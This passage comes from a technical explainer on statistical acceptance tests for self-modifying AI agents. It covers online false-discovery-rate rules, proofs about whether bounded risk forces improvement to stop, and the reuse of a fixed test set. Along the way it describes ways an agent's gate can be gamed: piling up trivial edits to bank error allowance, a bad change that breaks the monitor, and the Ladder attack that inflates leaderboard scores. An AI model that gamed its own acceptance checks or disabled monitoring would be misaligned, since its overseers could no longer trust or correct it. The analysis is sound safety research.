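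The rule keeps the sum of all levels so far at or below α times the number of acceptances. That sum is an upper estimate of the number of false acceptances, so the estimated share of acceptances that are false never exceeds α. For α = 0.05, s₀ = 0.025 and weights γ_j = 1/[j(j+1)], the levels are as follows.

| Test | Level with no acceptances | Level with an acceptance at every tenth test |
|---|---|---|
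| 1st | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 10th | 0.00023 | 0.00023 |
| 11th | 0.00019 | 0.0127 |
| 20th | 0.00006 | 0.00029 |
| 100th | 0.0000025 | 0.00071 |
| 101st | 0.0000024 | 0.0256 |
| 1,000th | 0.000000025 | 0.00076 |

When acceptances come at regular intervals, the level jumps after each one and then falls until the next. Its low point rises from 0.00023 at the 10th test and levels off at about 0.00077 while the acceptances continue. Over ten tests, which include one acceptance, the levels add up to about 0.05, so the ratio of the summed levels to acceptances meets the 5% target.

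This makes a large difference to an agent with a fixed supply of data. In the earlier example with 8,600 observations per test, the chance of detecting a one-point gain was 90% at a significance level of 0.05 but below 0.1% at the 10,000th test of the d/[k(k+1)] schedule. Under LORD++ with an acceptance every ten tests, the chance is about 40% at its lowest and over 80% right after an acceptance. These figures hold at both the 100th and the 10,000th test.

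Under LORD++, the test level still becomes very small during a long run without acceptances. If the same chain then goes 1,000 tests without one, the level drops to about 0.000005. An agent that finds its easy improvements first should expect the gaps between acceptances to get longer. Weights that fall more slowly help. With the default weights that Ramdas, Yang and colleagues suggest, the 10,000th test of a chain with no acceptances would have a level of about 0.00000008, which is still tiny but some 300 times the level that 1/[j(j+1)] gives.

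Robertson and colleagues describe a method in which an analyst may resubmit a failed test's result later, when the test level is higher, provided the decision to resubmit depends only on the fact that the test failed. A self-improving agent can hardly use this method, because its test level rises only after it accepts a modification, and accepting one replaces the incumbent that the old result compared the candidate with.

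### Charging less for good candidates

LORD++ deducts from the agent's error allowance for every test, including tests of real improvements, which can't produce a false acceptance. The agent doesn't know which candidates are real improvements, but *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) estimates what the deduction would be without those tests. It uses the p-value, the probability that a candidate no better than the incumbent would score at least as well as this one did. The p-value is above one half about half the time for a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent, but seldom for a real improvement.

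By default, SAFFRON subtracts twice the test level from the agent's error allowance when the p-value is above one half and nothing when it is below, so a useless candidate uses up the full level on average and a clear improvement uses almost nothing. Foster and Stine's rule is a special case in which the dividing line is the test level instead of one half.

When most proposals are good, SAFFRON can be more lenient than a fixed 5% test. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, its significance level sometimes rose above 0.05, and it found more real effects than uncorrected testing when over 70% of the hypotheses were real. This leniency is legitimate because, with so many good proposals, false acceptances under a fixed 5% test would be well below 5% of all acceptances.

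ADDIS, which Tian and Ramdas published in 2019, deals with candidates that are worse than the incumbent. Their p-values tend to be close to 1, and SAFFRON uses up error allowance on nearly all of them. ADDIS discards every p-value above one half, as if the test had never happened, and in effect doubles the rest to make up for the selection. If all the useless candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, this doesn't help, because the agent runs half as many tests on p-values twice as large. But a program that proposes edits to its own code will probably break things often, and ADDIS disregards most of those failures.

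Robertson and colleagues ran these rules on the mouse-gene data in which alpha-spending had found 795 effects.

| Rule | What the agent pays or earns | Effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | Pays for every test, earns nothing | 795 |
| LORD++ | Pays for every test, earns on each discovery | 8,517 |
| Alpha-investing (a modified version) | Pays only for failed tests | 9,906 |
| ADDIS | Ignores the weakest results altogether | 12,558 |
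| SAFFRON | Pays only when the p-value is above one half | 14,268 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method for controlling the FDR when all results are available at once, found 12,907 effects. SAFFRON found more while deciding one test at a time, but nobody knows how many of the extra effects are real. The tests are correlated because genes and traits are correlated. In an earlier simulation by Robertson and Wason with correlated tests, SAFFRON exceeded its FDR limit when real effects were rare, and the excess grew as the number of tests rose from 100 to 1,000. LORD++ stayed within its limit.

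Earning rules can also do worse than spending in a short chain. Robertson and colleagues applied both to seven treatment comparisons from STAMPEDE, a long-running trial of prostate cancer drugs, planning for at most 20. Spending accepted one drug, abiraterone, with a p-value of 0.001. LORD++ accepted none, and its threshold for the eighth comparison would have been 0.0002, compared with 0.0025 under spending. Robertson and colleagues expect the biggest gains from earning rules in streams of more than 1,000 tests.

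### Easy gains that pay for careless tests

An agent can save up the allowance it earns. Suppose an agent using Foster and Stine's rule accepts 1,000 real improvements in a row, which brings its wealth to about 50. It then runs out of good ideas and tests 1,000 useless candidates at a level of 0.0476, losing 0.05 of its wealth each time a candidate fails. It accepts about 48 of them and still has wealth left. False acceptances make up 4.5% of all acceptances in the chain, which is within the limit, even though all of the last 48 are false.

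Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call this piggybacking. They simulated it with 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which most were not. Under LORD++, the share of false discoveries among recent ones rose sharply after the switch, even though the rule limits the false discovery rate over the whole stream.

Their remedy is to give older acceptances less weight. At each test, they multiply the weight of every past acceptance, true or false, by a factor such as 0.99, and they control the false share of the weighted total. With a factor of 0.99, an acceptance from 100 tests ago has a weight of 0.37, and one from 500 tests ago has a weight of 0.007. In the simulation, this removed most of the spike but reduced power slightly.

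Fading also lets an agent recover from alpha-death. An agent with almost no wealth left can stop testing and wait while its record fades. With a factor of 0.99, the weight of a single acceptance falls below 0.1 after about 230 steps, and the agent may then start afresh with its full initial wealth. In a simulation in which 1% of hypotheses were real, the procedure with restarts resumed making discoveries after the ordinary version had permanently stopped. But each restart brings a new chance of error. If an agent restarts 100 times in a stream of useless candidates, with an independent 5% chance of a false acceptance each time, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. Restarting makes sense for a company testing web pages, because its old mistakes soon stop mattering, but it is riskier for a self-modifying agent, which builds on its old mistakes.

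Saved allowance also gives the agent a reason to propose trivial changes. Twenty genuine but unimportant fixes, each almost sure to pass, earn 1.0 in total, enough to cover one false acceptance of any size. This can happen without the agent intending it, because a search process that gets credit for accepted changes may well drift toward small, safe edits and accumulate allowance.

Ramdas, Yang and colleagues offer a partial defence: weight each test by its importance before running it. Accepting a change with a weight of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the count of acceptances and brings a net gain of at most 0.0005 in error allowance. The guarantee then covers the weighted false share and assumes independent tests. However, the weights also make tests of important changes more lenient, because the method is designed to avoid missing important discoveries. A designer who wants a stricter test for an edit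 to the agent's safety checks has to lower that test's level separately.

### When tests depend on one another

The proofs that LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS control the FDR assume that the p-value of each useless candidate is independent of all the others. A self-modifying agent breaks this assumption even if it draws fresh data for every test. If a useless candidate passes test 7 by luck, the agent adopts it, which changes what programs candidates 8, 9 and 10 are and how they score. Conditional validity still holds, so LORD++ and SAFFRON still control the mFDR. ADDIS needs a somewhat stronger condition on its useless candidates to control even the mFDR.

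Statisticians have relaxed the independence assumption in some cases. Fisher proved that LORD++ and SAFFRON control the FDR under a common form of positive dependence, in which, roughly, a low p-value in one test makes low p-values in the others more likely. Zrnic and colleagues adapted both rules to control the mFDR in streams where each test may depend in any way on recent tests. Some data fit neither description well. *Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026), which applies these methods to COVID-19 data, notes that strong dependence over time is intrinsic to infectious disease surveillance.

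SupLORD, the main algorithm in Xu and Ramdas's 2021 paper, controls the FDR itself under conditional validity alone. Its guarantee also holds whenever the user decides to stop. The FDR guarantee for LORD++ applies at a test number chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a run that an engineer ends because the latest version looks good.

SupLORD also bounds the probability that the false share in a single run ever goes above a chosen threshold. A bound on the average alone still allows very bad runs, since an average false share of 5% is compatible with one run in ten having a share of 50% and the rest having none. In one experiment, Xu and Ramdas set the threshold at 15% and the probability at 5%, with the limit taking effect after 30 acceptances. Delaying the limit gives the procedure more power. An earlier version of LORD with a similar guarantee made a few discoveries and then practically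 none, and it did no better than alpha-spending.

For tests that depend on one another in unknown ways, e-values give the simplest argument. An e-value is the gambler's wealth at the moment the agent stops a test, and for a useless candidate it averages at most 1. Xu and Ramdas's e-LOND, from 2024, uses the LOND levels and accepts candidate t when its e-value reaches 1/α_t. If a useless candidate passes, it adds one mistake to a total of at least 1 + A acceptances, where A is the number before it, so it contributes at most 1/(1 + A) to the false share. Its e-value was at least 1/α_t, so this contribution is at most

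e-value × α_t/(1 + A) = e-value × 0.05 × γ_t.

The e-value averages at most 1, so the average contribution is at most 0.05 × γ_t, and these amounts add up to 0.05 over the whole chain. As with the union bound, the sum doesn't depend on how the tests are related.

The drawback of e-LOND is that it uses LOND's shrinking levels, which reduce its power. At the 100th test of a chain with an acceptance every ten tests, e-LOND requires an e-value of about 20,000, while the LORD++ level corresponds to 1,400. A gambler who stakes half their wealth on every task needs 25 straight wins to reach the e-LOND threshold and 18 to reach the LORD++ one. *e-GAI* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, recovers some of the lost power by adjusting the levels as testing proceeds.

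### Refunds when the truth comes out

All these rules assume that the agent never learns which acceptances were mistakes, but sometimes it does, for instance when a fault shows up in use. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, extend LORD++ and SAFFRON to use such feedback. If it shows that a candidate was a real improvement, that candidate's test could not have produced a false acceptance, so the agent gets back the significance level it used and distributes it over later tests. The feedback may come late and may cover only the accepted candidates.

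How much this helps depends on when the good candidates arrive. In the LORD++ example, the 100th candidate passes at a level of 0.00071. If it later proves to be real, the refund is 0.00071, tiny compared with the 0.05 already earned by the acceptance. For a real improvement tested right after an acceptance, at a level of 0.0256, the refund is about half of that 0.05. Refunds therefore help most in streams with many good candidates. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, the feedback version of SAFFRON had higher levels than the feedback version of LORD++ when 20% of hypotheses were real, but LORD++ overtook it as the proportion rose.

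When feedback shows that an acceptance was false, the rule withholds the refund but doesn't take back the 0.05 it granted for that acceptance. The rule also requires the feedback to be true. An agent that reruns a candidate on ten times as many tasks gets a better estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover refunds based on estimates.

*SCORE* (2026) presents a framework for refunding overshoot, which occurs, for example, when a candidate needs an e-value of 1,000 and reaches 50,000. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (2025) develops alpha-investing for chains in which each test is itself sequential.

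Other recent work tracks the error allowance in software, since an agent that loses track of a few hundred failed tests will overestimate how much it has left. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) builds a conservative form of LORD into a system for automated research. It adds α − s₀ to the allowance for every discovery, half of what LORD++ adds in the example. *Tacet* (2026) is a programming language that tracks statistical validity automatically. One of its test cases is a leaderboard with 8,911 comparisons that aren't independent, so if none of the models differed, the chance of at least one false finding with each comparison tested at the 5% level could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

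### What a 5% limit means for progress

At a limit of 5%, 2,000 acceptances may include about 100 bad ones. Whether the agent still gets better depends on the size of the gains and losses. Let g be the average gain from a good change and h the average loss from a bad one. If a share q of acceptances is bad, the average progress per acceptance is (1 − q)g − qh, which is positive as long as

q < g/(g + h).

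If a good change adds 0.01 percentage points to the success rate and a bad one subtracts 0.05, the agent improves on average as long as fewer than one in six accepted changes are bad. If 5% are bad, its 2,000 accepted changes add 19 points and subtract 5, for a net gain of 14. At that rate, the net gain would be zero if a bad change did 19 times as much harm as a good change did good.

The q in this condition is the number of bad acceptances across all runs divided by the number of acceptances, which is essentially the mFDR. A limit on the FDR doesn't ensure progress. If nineteen runs in twenty accept one good change each and the twentieth accepts 1,000 bad ones, the FDR is 5%, but 98% of all acceptances are bad and the average result is a loss. So the mFDR, which Foster and Stine called weaker, is the right measure for average progress, and LORD++ and SAFFRON can control it even when the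 tests aren't independent.

SupLORD's guarantee is more useful to someone who runs a single agent, who may care less about the average over runs. With the gains and losses above, the agent still comes out slightly ahead if 15% of its acceptances are false. At the settings Xu and Ramdas used, SupLORD would therefore give at least a 95% chance of staying ahead from the 30th acceptance on, if the changes in that run have typical sizes.

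In practice h may be small, because many false acceptances change nothing, and the worse a candidate is, the less likely it is to pass. In the example with 8,600 observations, a candidate that is one percentage point worse than the incumbent passes a 5% test about twice in a million tries. Large losses are more likely to come from harm that the test doesn't measure, such as a change that doesn't affect scores but occasionally deletes the user's files.

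Averaging gains and losses is misleading when a rare false acceptance can ruin the agent for good. Suppose one false acceptance in 1,000 does this, with a loss of 60 points. That raises h from 0.05 to about 0.11, and the condition becomes q < 8.3%. An agent with q at 5% meets the condition and has an expected net gain of 8 points over 2,000 acceptances. But 100 of those acceptances are false, which makes the chance of ruin 9.5%. After 20,000 acceptances it is 63%, and in an endless chain ruin is practically certain. The formula still gives a positive result because it includes gains from changes that a ruined agent never gets to make.

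An FDR rule lets the number of false acceptances grow as long as the agent keeps accepting changes. Alpha-spending with a 5% error budget keeps the expected number at or below 0.05 over the whole chain. If each false acceptance has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin, the total chance of ruin is at most 1 in 20,000, however long the agent runs. Changes that could do irreversible damage therefore need control of the familywise error rate, even though this leads to alpha-death, where too little of the error budget is left to accept almost any new change.

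An agent's designers could put edits to prompts and search strategies under LORD++, and edits to backups, permissions and the evaluator under a fixed budget. They would have to sort the changes before testing them, so a prompt edit with unexpectedly drastic effects would still be tested under LORD++, the more lenient rule.

Rollback lets the agent use the lenient rule for a wider range of changes. If monitoring finds and reverses 80 of the 100 bad changes before they do much harm, the loss in the first example falls from 5 points to about 1, and the agent could tolerate a false share of up to one half. But decisions to reverse changes also rely on noisy data. An agent that mistakenly reverses 500 good changes and no bad ones is left with 100 bad changes among 1,500, which raises the false share from 5% to 6.7%. The guarantees cover acceptances as the agent makes them, so they may not hold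 for the changes that remain after some are reversed.

Reversing an old change can also undo good ones. If fifty later edits depend on it, the agent has to drop them or test them again without it. A rollback restores only the agent's own code and weights. It can't recall an email the agent has sent or recover a customer's database that had no backup. If the bad change also broke the monitor, it's possible that nobody will notice a rollback is needed.

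## Whether a bounded total risk forces improvement to stop

An agent with a fixed limit on its total risk of false acceptance has to keep making its tests stricter, and stricter tests also reject more real improvements. The agent can still go on improving forever if its chance of accepting a real improvement falls slowly enough. If that chance falls too fast, the expected number of accepted improvements is finite even in an endless chain, so the agent eventually accepts its last one.

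Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that improvement stops in this way under almost any schedule an engineer would choose, as long as the agent judges its candidates on imperfect evidence.

### Finite risk and endless improvement

Scrivens divides candidates into safe and unsafe ones. The mathematics is the same if "good" means better than the incumbent and "bad" means no better. Let δₙ be the probability that test n accepts a bad candidate, averaged over the bad candidates the agent might propose. Since it is an average, it can't exceed the test level. Let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the same average for good candidates, which is the power of the test. Scrivens looks for an acceptance rule that meets two conditions:

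δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite,

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The sum of the δs is the expected number of false acceptances if every candidate is bad, and the sum of the TPRs is the expected number of improvements if every candidate is good. An agent can keep its total risk finite by rejecting everything, but then it never improves. If it instead tests forever at a level of 0.001, it can improve without limit, but its total risk also grows without limit.

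### Why a strict test loses good candidates

Let x be everything a test observes about a candidate, such as its score on 500 tasks. The likelihood ratio ℓ(x) is the number of times more often good candidates produce x than bad ones do. Suppose the test accepts whenever x falls in some region A. Then δ is the probability that a bad candidate lands in A. Weighting each outcome by ℓ turns its frequency among bad candidates into its frequency among good ones, so

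TPR = average over bad candidates of [ℓ(x) if x is in A, otherwise 0].

Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives for any number a above 1

TPR ≤ (average of ℓᵃ over bad candidates)^(1/a) × δ^(1 − 1/a).

The first factor depends on how much good and bad candidates overlap, and the acceptance rule has no effect on it. Calling it C and writing b for 1 − 1/a gives the inequality for a single test:

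TPR ≤ C × δᵇ.

For example, suppose the evidence for bad candidates follows a bell curve centred on 0 and the evidence for good ones follows a bell curve centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The separation, which is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, is then 1. With a = 3, C is about 2.72 and b is 2/3. If the test accepts one in a million bad candidates, it can accept at most about 2.72 in 10,000 good ones.

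If the risk falls as a power of n, so that δₙ = c/nᵖ with p greater than 1, then TPRₙ is at most C × cᵇ/n^(pb). These bounds have a finite sum whenever pb is greater than 1. A larger a brings b closer to 1, so a suitable a exists for every p above 1, provided that C stays finite, as it always does for bell curves. This result is Scrivens's Theorem 1. Scrivens acknowledges that the inequality for a single test was already standard, and the new step is to add it up over a chain.

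The schedule d/[k(k+1)] falls roughly as 1/k². At d = 0.05 and a separation of 1, the best possible test accepts an average of only about 0.6 good candidates over an endless chain, even if every candidate is good.

### Schedules that fall more slowly

The proof fails for schedules such as 1/(n × log²n), which have a finite sum but fall more slowly than 1/nᵖ for any p above 1. Scrivens treats them as an edge case outside "the practically relevant regime", but Sengupta's schedule for self-evolving agents has this form.

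With bell curves, such a schedule meets both conditions. At a separation of 1, the best test accepts good candidates roughly e^√(2 log(1/δ)) times as often as bad ones. This factor grows faster than any power of log n, so it eventually outweighs the log²n in the schedule. From then on TPRₙ is larger than 1/n, and because the sum of 1/n diverges, the expected number of improvements is infinite even though the total risk is finite.

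They would arrive very slowly, however. Scrivens's Theorem 5 sets a ceiling on the number of good acceptances in a finite chain, whatever the schedule. For bell curves with separation s, the best test has

TPR(δ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Each extra bit of risk allowed to a test buys less acceptance than the last, so equal shares work best. A chain of N tests with total risk B can therefore accept at most

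N × TPR(B/N)

good candidates on average. For a million tests with B = 1 and s = 1, each test gets a risk of one in a million. The point on the bell curve with that share below it is −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and the share below −3.75 is 0.000087. Over a million tests, that makes about 87 good acceptances.

The ceiling for 10,000 tests is about 33, so running 100 times as many, a million, less than triples it. A total risk of 1 is also generous, because it allows one false acceptance on average if all candidates are bad. With a budget of 0.05, the ceiling for a million tests is about eight. If only one candidate in twenty is good, the agent should expect a twentieth of these numbers.

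### What happens when the evidence grows

The ceiling of 87 assumes that the separation is 1 at every test. If good and bad candidates overlap only because the agent measures them on a limited number of tasks, the agent can increase the separation by running more tasks. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many tasks double the separation. The table shows the effect for a million tests with a total risk of 1.

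| Evidence per test | Separation | Good candidates accepted | Ceiling for a million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 0.009% | 87 |
| 4× | 2 | 0.3% | 2,950 |
| 9× | 3 | 4% | 39,800 |
| 16× | 4 | 23% | 226,000 |
| 25× | 5 | 60% | 597,000 |
| 36× | 6 | 89% | 894,000 |

With 36 times the evidence, the agent can accept about 10,000 times as many good candidates at the same total risk. In the earlier example, where two versions differ on 10% of tasks, increasing the number of tasks from 1,000 to 36,000 raises the separation for a gain of one percentage point from 1 to 6.

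In an endless chain, each test needs more evidence than the last, but the amount grows slowly. To accept 90% of candidates with that one-point gain under d/[k(k+1)], the agent needs about 10,500 tasks at the first test, 44,000 at the thousandth and 76,000 at the millionth. If it can always get that much data and keeps finding gains of that size, it can go on accepting 90% of them forever, and its chance of ever making a false acceptance stays below 5%. A bounded total risk therefore doesn't force improvement to stop, although improvement does stop if the risk allowed per test falls in this way while the evidence per test stays fixed.

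If the sample size is fixed, later tests will more often end without a clear result. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that a deployment study report both its error guarantee and the probability of accepting improvements of stated sizes.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proves a related theorem for TRUST, a rule that limits the share of bad acceptances instead of the chance of any. In a chain of T rounds with n tasks per test, the expected share of improving candidates that TRUST wrongly rejects is at most T × e^(−κn), where κ is a positive constant, once the samples are large enough. For a chain of any fixed length, that share goes to zero as n grows. However, the proof requires a rule that tolerates a small loss in each accepted candidate and a pool of tasks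 much larger than the sample for each test.

### When more measurements don't help

Scrivens had in mind a different kind of gate, which uses a candidate's parameters, or a summary of them, to predict whether the candidate is safe without running it. Reading the same parameters 36 times gives the same numbers each time. If those numbers are similar for safe and unsafe candidates, repeated readings can't separate the two groups any further, and the ceiling applies in full.

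The separation can be very small. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) made random changes to the neural networks controlling three simulated robots and measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091. With a separation of 0.091 and a total risk of 1, the ceiling on good acceptances in a million tests is below two. Collecting more examples to train the predictor won't remove the overlap between good and bad changes. Scrivens also estimates that a learned gate whose error rate falls as 1/nᵖ needs a training set that grows as n²ᵖ, far faster than the logarithmic growth that direct trials require.

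The same paper tests eighteen classifiers on a network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All eighteen fail the two conditions, including a deep network that classified its training examples perfectly. These failures support the theorem less than they seem to, because most of the classifiers used thresholds that didn't tighten as the chain went on, and any rule with a constant chance of false acceptance accumulates unlimited risk. The runs therefore don't show how many good candidates a tightening gate would reject.

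Gates that run the candidate give a more informative comparison. Scrivens adapted three methods from safe reinforcement learning and tested each with short trial runs and with the complete safety evaluation. For a gate based on constrained policy optimisation, total false acceptances over the experiment fell from 17 with short trials to zero with the complete evaluation. For a "safety shield" they fell from 54 to zero. Both gates still accepted good candidates, though fewer than before. For the third gate, false acceptances rose from 34 to 52. Scrivens discounts the two successes because those gates were in effect running the safety evaluation. But they show a way around the ceiling for an agent that can do the same. On the obstacle task, one complete evaluation took 0.41 seconds.

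Running the candidate helps only if the trials can reveal the fault. If a change makes the agent occasionally delete the user's files, but no test task includes files to delete, the separation for that fault is zero, however many tasks the agent runs.

### Proving safety instead of testing for it

Scrivens's own way out is to replace the test with a proof. The agent starts from a version that has passed a full safety check with some margin m to spare. In the robot example, m is the closest the robot comes to any obstacle. Suppose someone can also prove that moving the network's parameters by a distance D shifts the robot's path by at most L × D. Then every version within a distance of

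r = m/L

of the starting point is safe. The gate measures how far a candidate is from the starting point and accepts it if the distance is less than r. It never accepts an unsafe candidate, and it accepts a fixed share of the safe ones, so it meets both conditions. Scrivens compares the ceiling of 87 with about 500,000 acceptances for a gate of this kind that accepts half of the candidates in a million steps.

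That comparison favors the verifier. It accepts half of the candidates only if the changes are small enough that about half fall within r. For the 240-parameter network, this required changes about thirty times smaller than those used with the classifiers. With changes as large as the classifiers' were, the verifier would have accepted fewer than one candidate in a million.

The agent can also accept changes forever without making progress, since every accepted version lies within r of one starting point. To move beyond that distance, the agent has to run the full safety check on a new version and draw a new ball around it, which Scrivens calls ball chaining. The proof covers only safety. A candidate inside the ball may perform worse than the incumbent, so the gate can still make false acceptances, if that term includes adopting changes that don't help.

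The guarantee depends on a correct value for L. Scrivens derived one mathematically for networks of up to 17,408 parameters. At the largest size, that value gave a radius of 0.00003, about 800 times smaller than the radius from an estimated L. The experiments on language models used estimates of L, so the guarantee could fail for them.

The GPT-2 experiment shows how little such a test can establish. Scrivens attached 147,456 trainable parameters to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and trained them for 30 steps. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than twice the trained model's perplexity of 16.3. Scrivens estimated L by changing the parameters in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five as a precaution. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it.

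Fifty safe results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The changes also posed little danger, since none of those inside the ball raised perplexity by more than about 0.05. The formula gives a radius of r = 97 for m = 16.31 and the estimate L = 0.168, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the starting parameter vector. If any of the eight unsafe versions outside the ball was less than 97 away, the estimate of L was too low, and the uncapped gate would have accepted that version.

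Other experiments in the companion paper did produce failures. In a robot-arm task with added obstacles, one run in five accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the gate approved 79% of 200 training steps, and testing with ten safety prompts found no violation. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and so did the final model. Even with a correct value of L, only the kind of safety that the full check measures would carry over.

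### A limit that holds for every schedule

The exception for slowly falling schedules depends on good candidates occasionally scoring so well that a bad one would almost never match them. This can happen when scores follow bell curves, because the likelihood ratio then has no upper limit. Wu and colleagues prove that if the ratio does have a limit, no schedule with a finite total risk allows improvements to continue indefinitely.

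Take one test with level αₖ and consider every result it might produce. Suppose that no result is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a reference candidate that is no better than the incumbent. The test accepts the reference candidate with probability at most αₖ. Adding up the results that lead to acceptance gives

P(accept the actual candidate) ≤ C × P(accept the reference candidate) ≤ C × αₖ.

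The levels add up to at most d, so over the whole chain

expected number of acceptances ≤ C × d.

If an endless chain had any chance of producing infinitely many acceptances, the expected number of acceptances would be infinite. That number is finite, so with probability 1 the agent accepts only finitely many changes. This holds whether or not the tests are independent, and however fast the levels fall. The argument is the single-test inequality with b = 1.

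The proposition applies to any agent that uses at most N win-or-loss observations per test. If the reference candidate wins each task with probability one half, it produces any given sequence of N results with probability 1/2ᴺ. The actual candidate produces that sequence with probability at most 1, so C is at most 2ᴺ. With eight observations and d = 0.05, the agent accepts at most 256 × 0.05 = 12.8 changes on average, however long it runs. If test k has level d/[k(k+1)], the agent stops accepting changes by the fourth test. That test has a level of 0.0025, but the reference candidate wins all eight tasks with probability 0.0039, so no candidate can pass that test or any later one.

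Wu and colleagues' simulations allow 512 observations per test. The limit is then 2⁵¹² × 0.05, or about 7 × 10¹⁵², and under d/[k(k+1)], 512 straight wins would be enough to pass until about test 2.6 × 10⁷⁶. As Wu and colleagues say, such a number can't predict when a real agent will stop. For a candidate that wins 55% of tasks, they calculate that the best possible test with 512 observations accepts it 62% of the time at the first test and 15% of the time at the tenth. By the thousandth test, the chance is about 0.1%. In an endless chain of such candidates, these chances add up to roughly a dozen expected acceptances, about half of them in the first 100 tests. Acceptances do end, as the proposition states, but its bound is some 150 orders of magnitude too high for this chain.

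An agent that collects more evidence as the chain gets longer falls outside the result, because no single C covers all its tests. Suppose the number of observations grows as log₂k. The limit on the likelihood ratio at test k is then k, and under d/[k(k+1)] the bound on the chance of acceptance is

k × d/[k(k+1)] = d/(k+1).

These bounds have an infinite sum, so the argument no longer limits the number of acceptances. Even so, log₂k observations may not be enough to keep improving, and a modest gain requires many times more. But the sample sizes in the one-point example also grow as log k, and they keep acceptance at 90%. Wu and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that every system with a lifetime limit on its errors must stop improving.

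### The ceiling in a validation rule

A maximum score also limits improvement. If an agent's score is a success rate, it can't rise above 100%, so an agent that never gets worse can make at most 100 improvements of one percentage point each. For improvements to continue forever, the gains must shrink toward zero.

Cai and colleagues show that their rule, which adds up certified gains over the adopted steps, can stop well before the agent reaches a perfect score. The rule permits a limited average change on the tasks the current version already handles. To check for an overall improvement, it takes the candidate's gain on tasks the current version fails and subtracts both the allowance for evaluation error and the full permitted change, regardless of how much the candidate actually lost.

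Let Z be the share of tasks the agent fails, t the permitted average change on the tasks it handles and e the allowance for error. The agent can gain at most its distance from a perfect score, so further improvement can pass only if

current score < 1 − (1 − Z) × t − e.

If each task counts as a success or a failure, the current score is 1 − Z. With t = 0.05 and e = 0.02, the agent can't certify another improvement once its score exceeds about 93.3%. Beyond that point, the rule would reject even a candidate that fixed every remaining failure and broke nothing, because it would still count losses against the candidate that the candidate didn't cause. A smaller t raises this limit but disqualifies more candidates.

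The second rule measures how much each candidate loses on the tasks the current version handles, and subtracts that loss instead of the full permitted amount. A candidate that breaks nothing then has to overcome only the evaluation error. With the same e, such candidates can keep passing until the score is close to 98%. The proof constructs a case above the first rule's ceiling where the second rule accepts a candidate that has no losses and closes half the remaining gap.

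Evaluation must become more precise as scores approach 100%. Let u be the distance to a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, with the failure rate held fixed, the number of runs needed in the worst case to reliably recognise a gain of u/2 grows at least in proportion to 1/u. The proved minimum is tiny (two runs when Z = 0.2 and u = 0.01), so only its growth is informative. If every accepted change halves u, the minimum rises about a thousandfold over ten acceptances. The stricter levels of d/[k(k+1)] raise the number of runs needed to detect a fixed gain only sevenfold over a million tests.

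An agent can also stall because it no longer proposes anything good. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a worthwhile change, a batch of 20 contains at least one only 18% of the time, and no acceptance rule can find one more often than that. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a real improvement leaves the agent unable to generate another.

To tell the two causes apart, they suggest re-evaluating candidates, including rejected ones, on fresh tasks. They tried this with an agent that solves data-science programming problems. With one of three methods of generating changes, 33 of 96 candidates appeared good enough on the fresh tasks, but the rule had approved none of them. One rejected candidate had an estimated gain on previously failed tasks equal to 14.6 percentage points of all tasks. The rule required a guaranteed gain of 5 points, but with only 48 validation tasks it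 could guarantee no more than 3.8. Further runs on 56 other tasks showed, with 95% confidence, that the candidate improved the agent's overall success rate on them by at least 5.5 points.

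## Judging every change on the same test set

The guarantees so far assume that the agent tests each candidate on tasks drawn after the candidate is final. Labelled tasks are often scarce, so many agents judge every change on one fixed test set instead.

Reusing the tasks doesn't by itself invalidate the union bound, because the bound doesn't require the tests to be independent. If a developer writes down 1,000 candidates in advance and compares each with the original version at a significance level of 0.00005, the chance of any false acceptance is at most 5%, even if every comparison uses the same tasks.

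The problem is that a self-improving agent chooses each candidate in light of earlier results. When a useless edit passes because it happens to suit these particular tasks, the agent builds on it, and its next proposals are more likely to suit the same tasks. Given that history, a useless candidate can pass far more often than its test level allows. Conditional validity then fails, and the sum of the test levels no longer limits the total risk. (A betting test such as the one in *PACE* has the same weakness on a reused set.)

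### What a yes or no gives away

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant in a machine-learning competition can inflate their score using only the scores of earlier submissions. Each test case has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The attacker submits random guesses and keeps the submissions that score at least 50%. On average, these agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, so a majority vote among them scores higher still. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 61% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new cases. With k submissions and n labels, the gap between the two scores grows in proportion to √(k/n).

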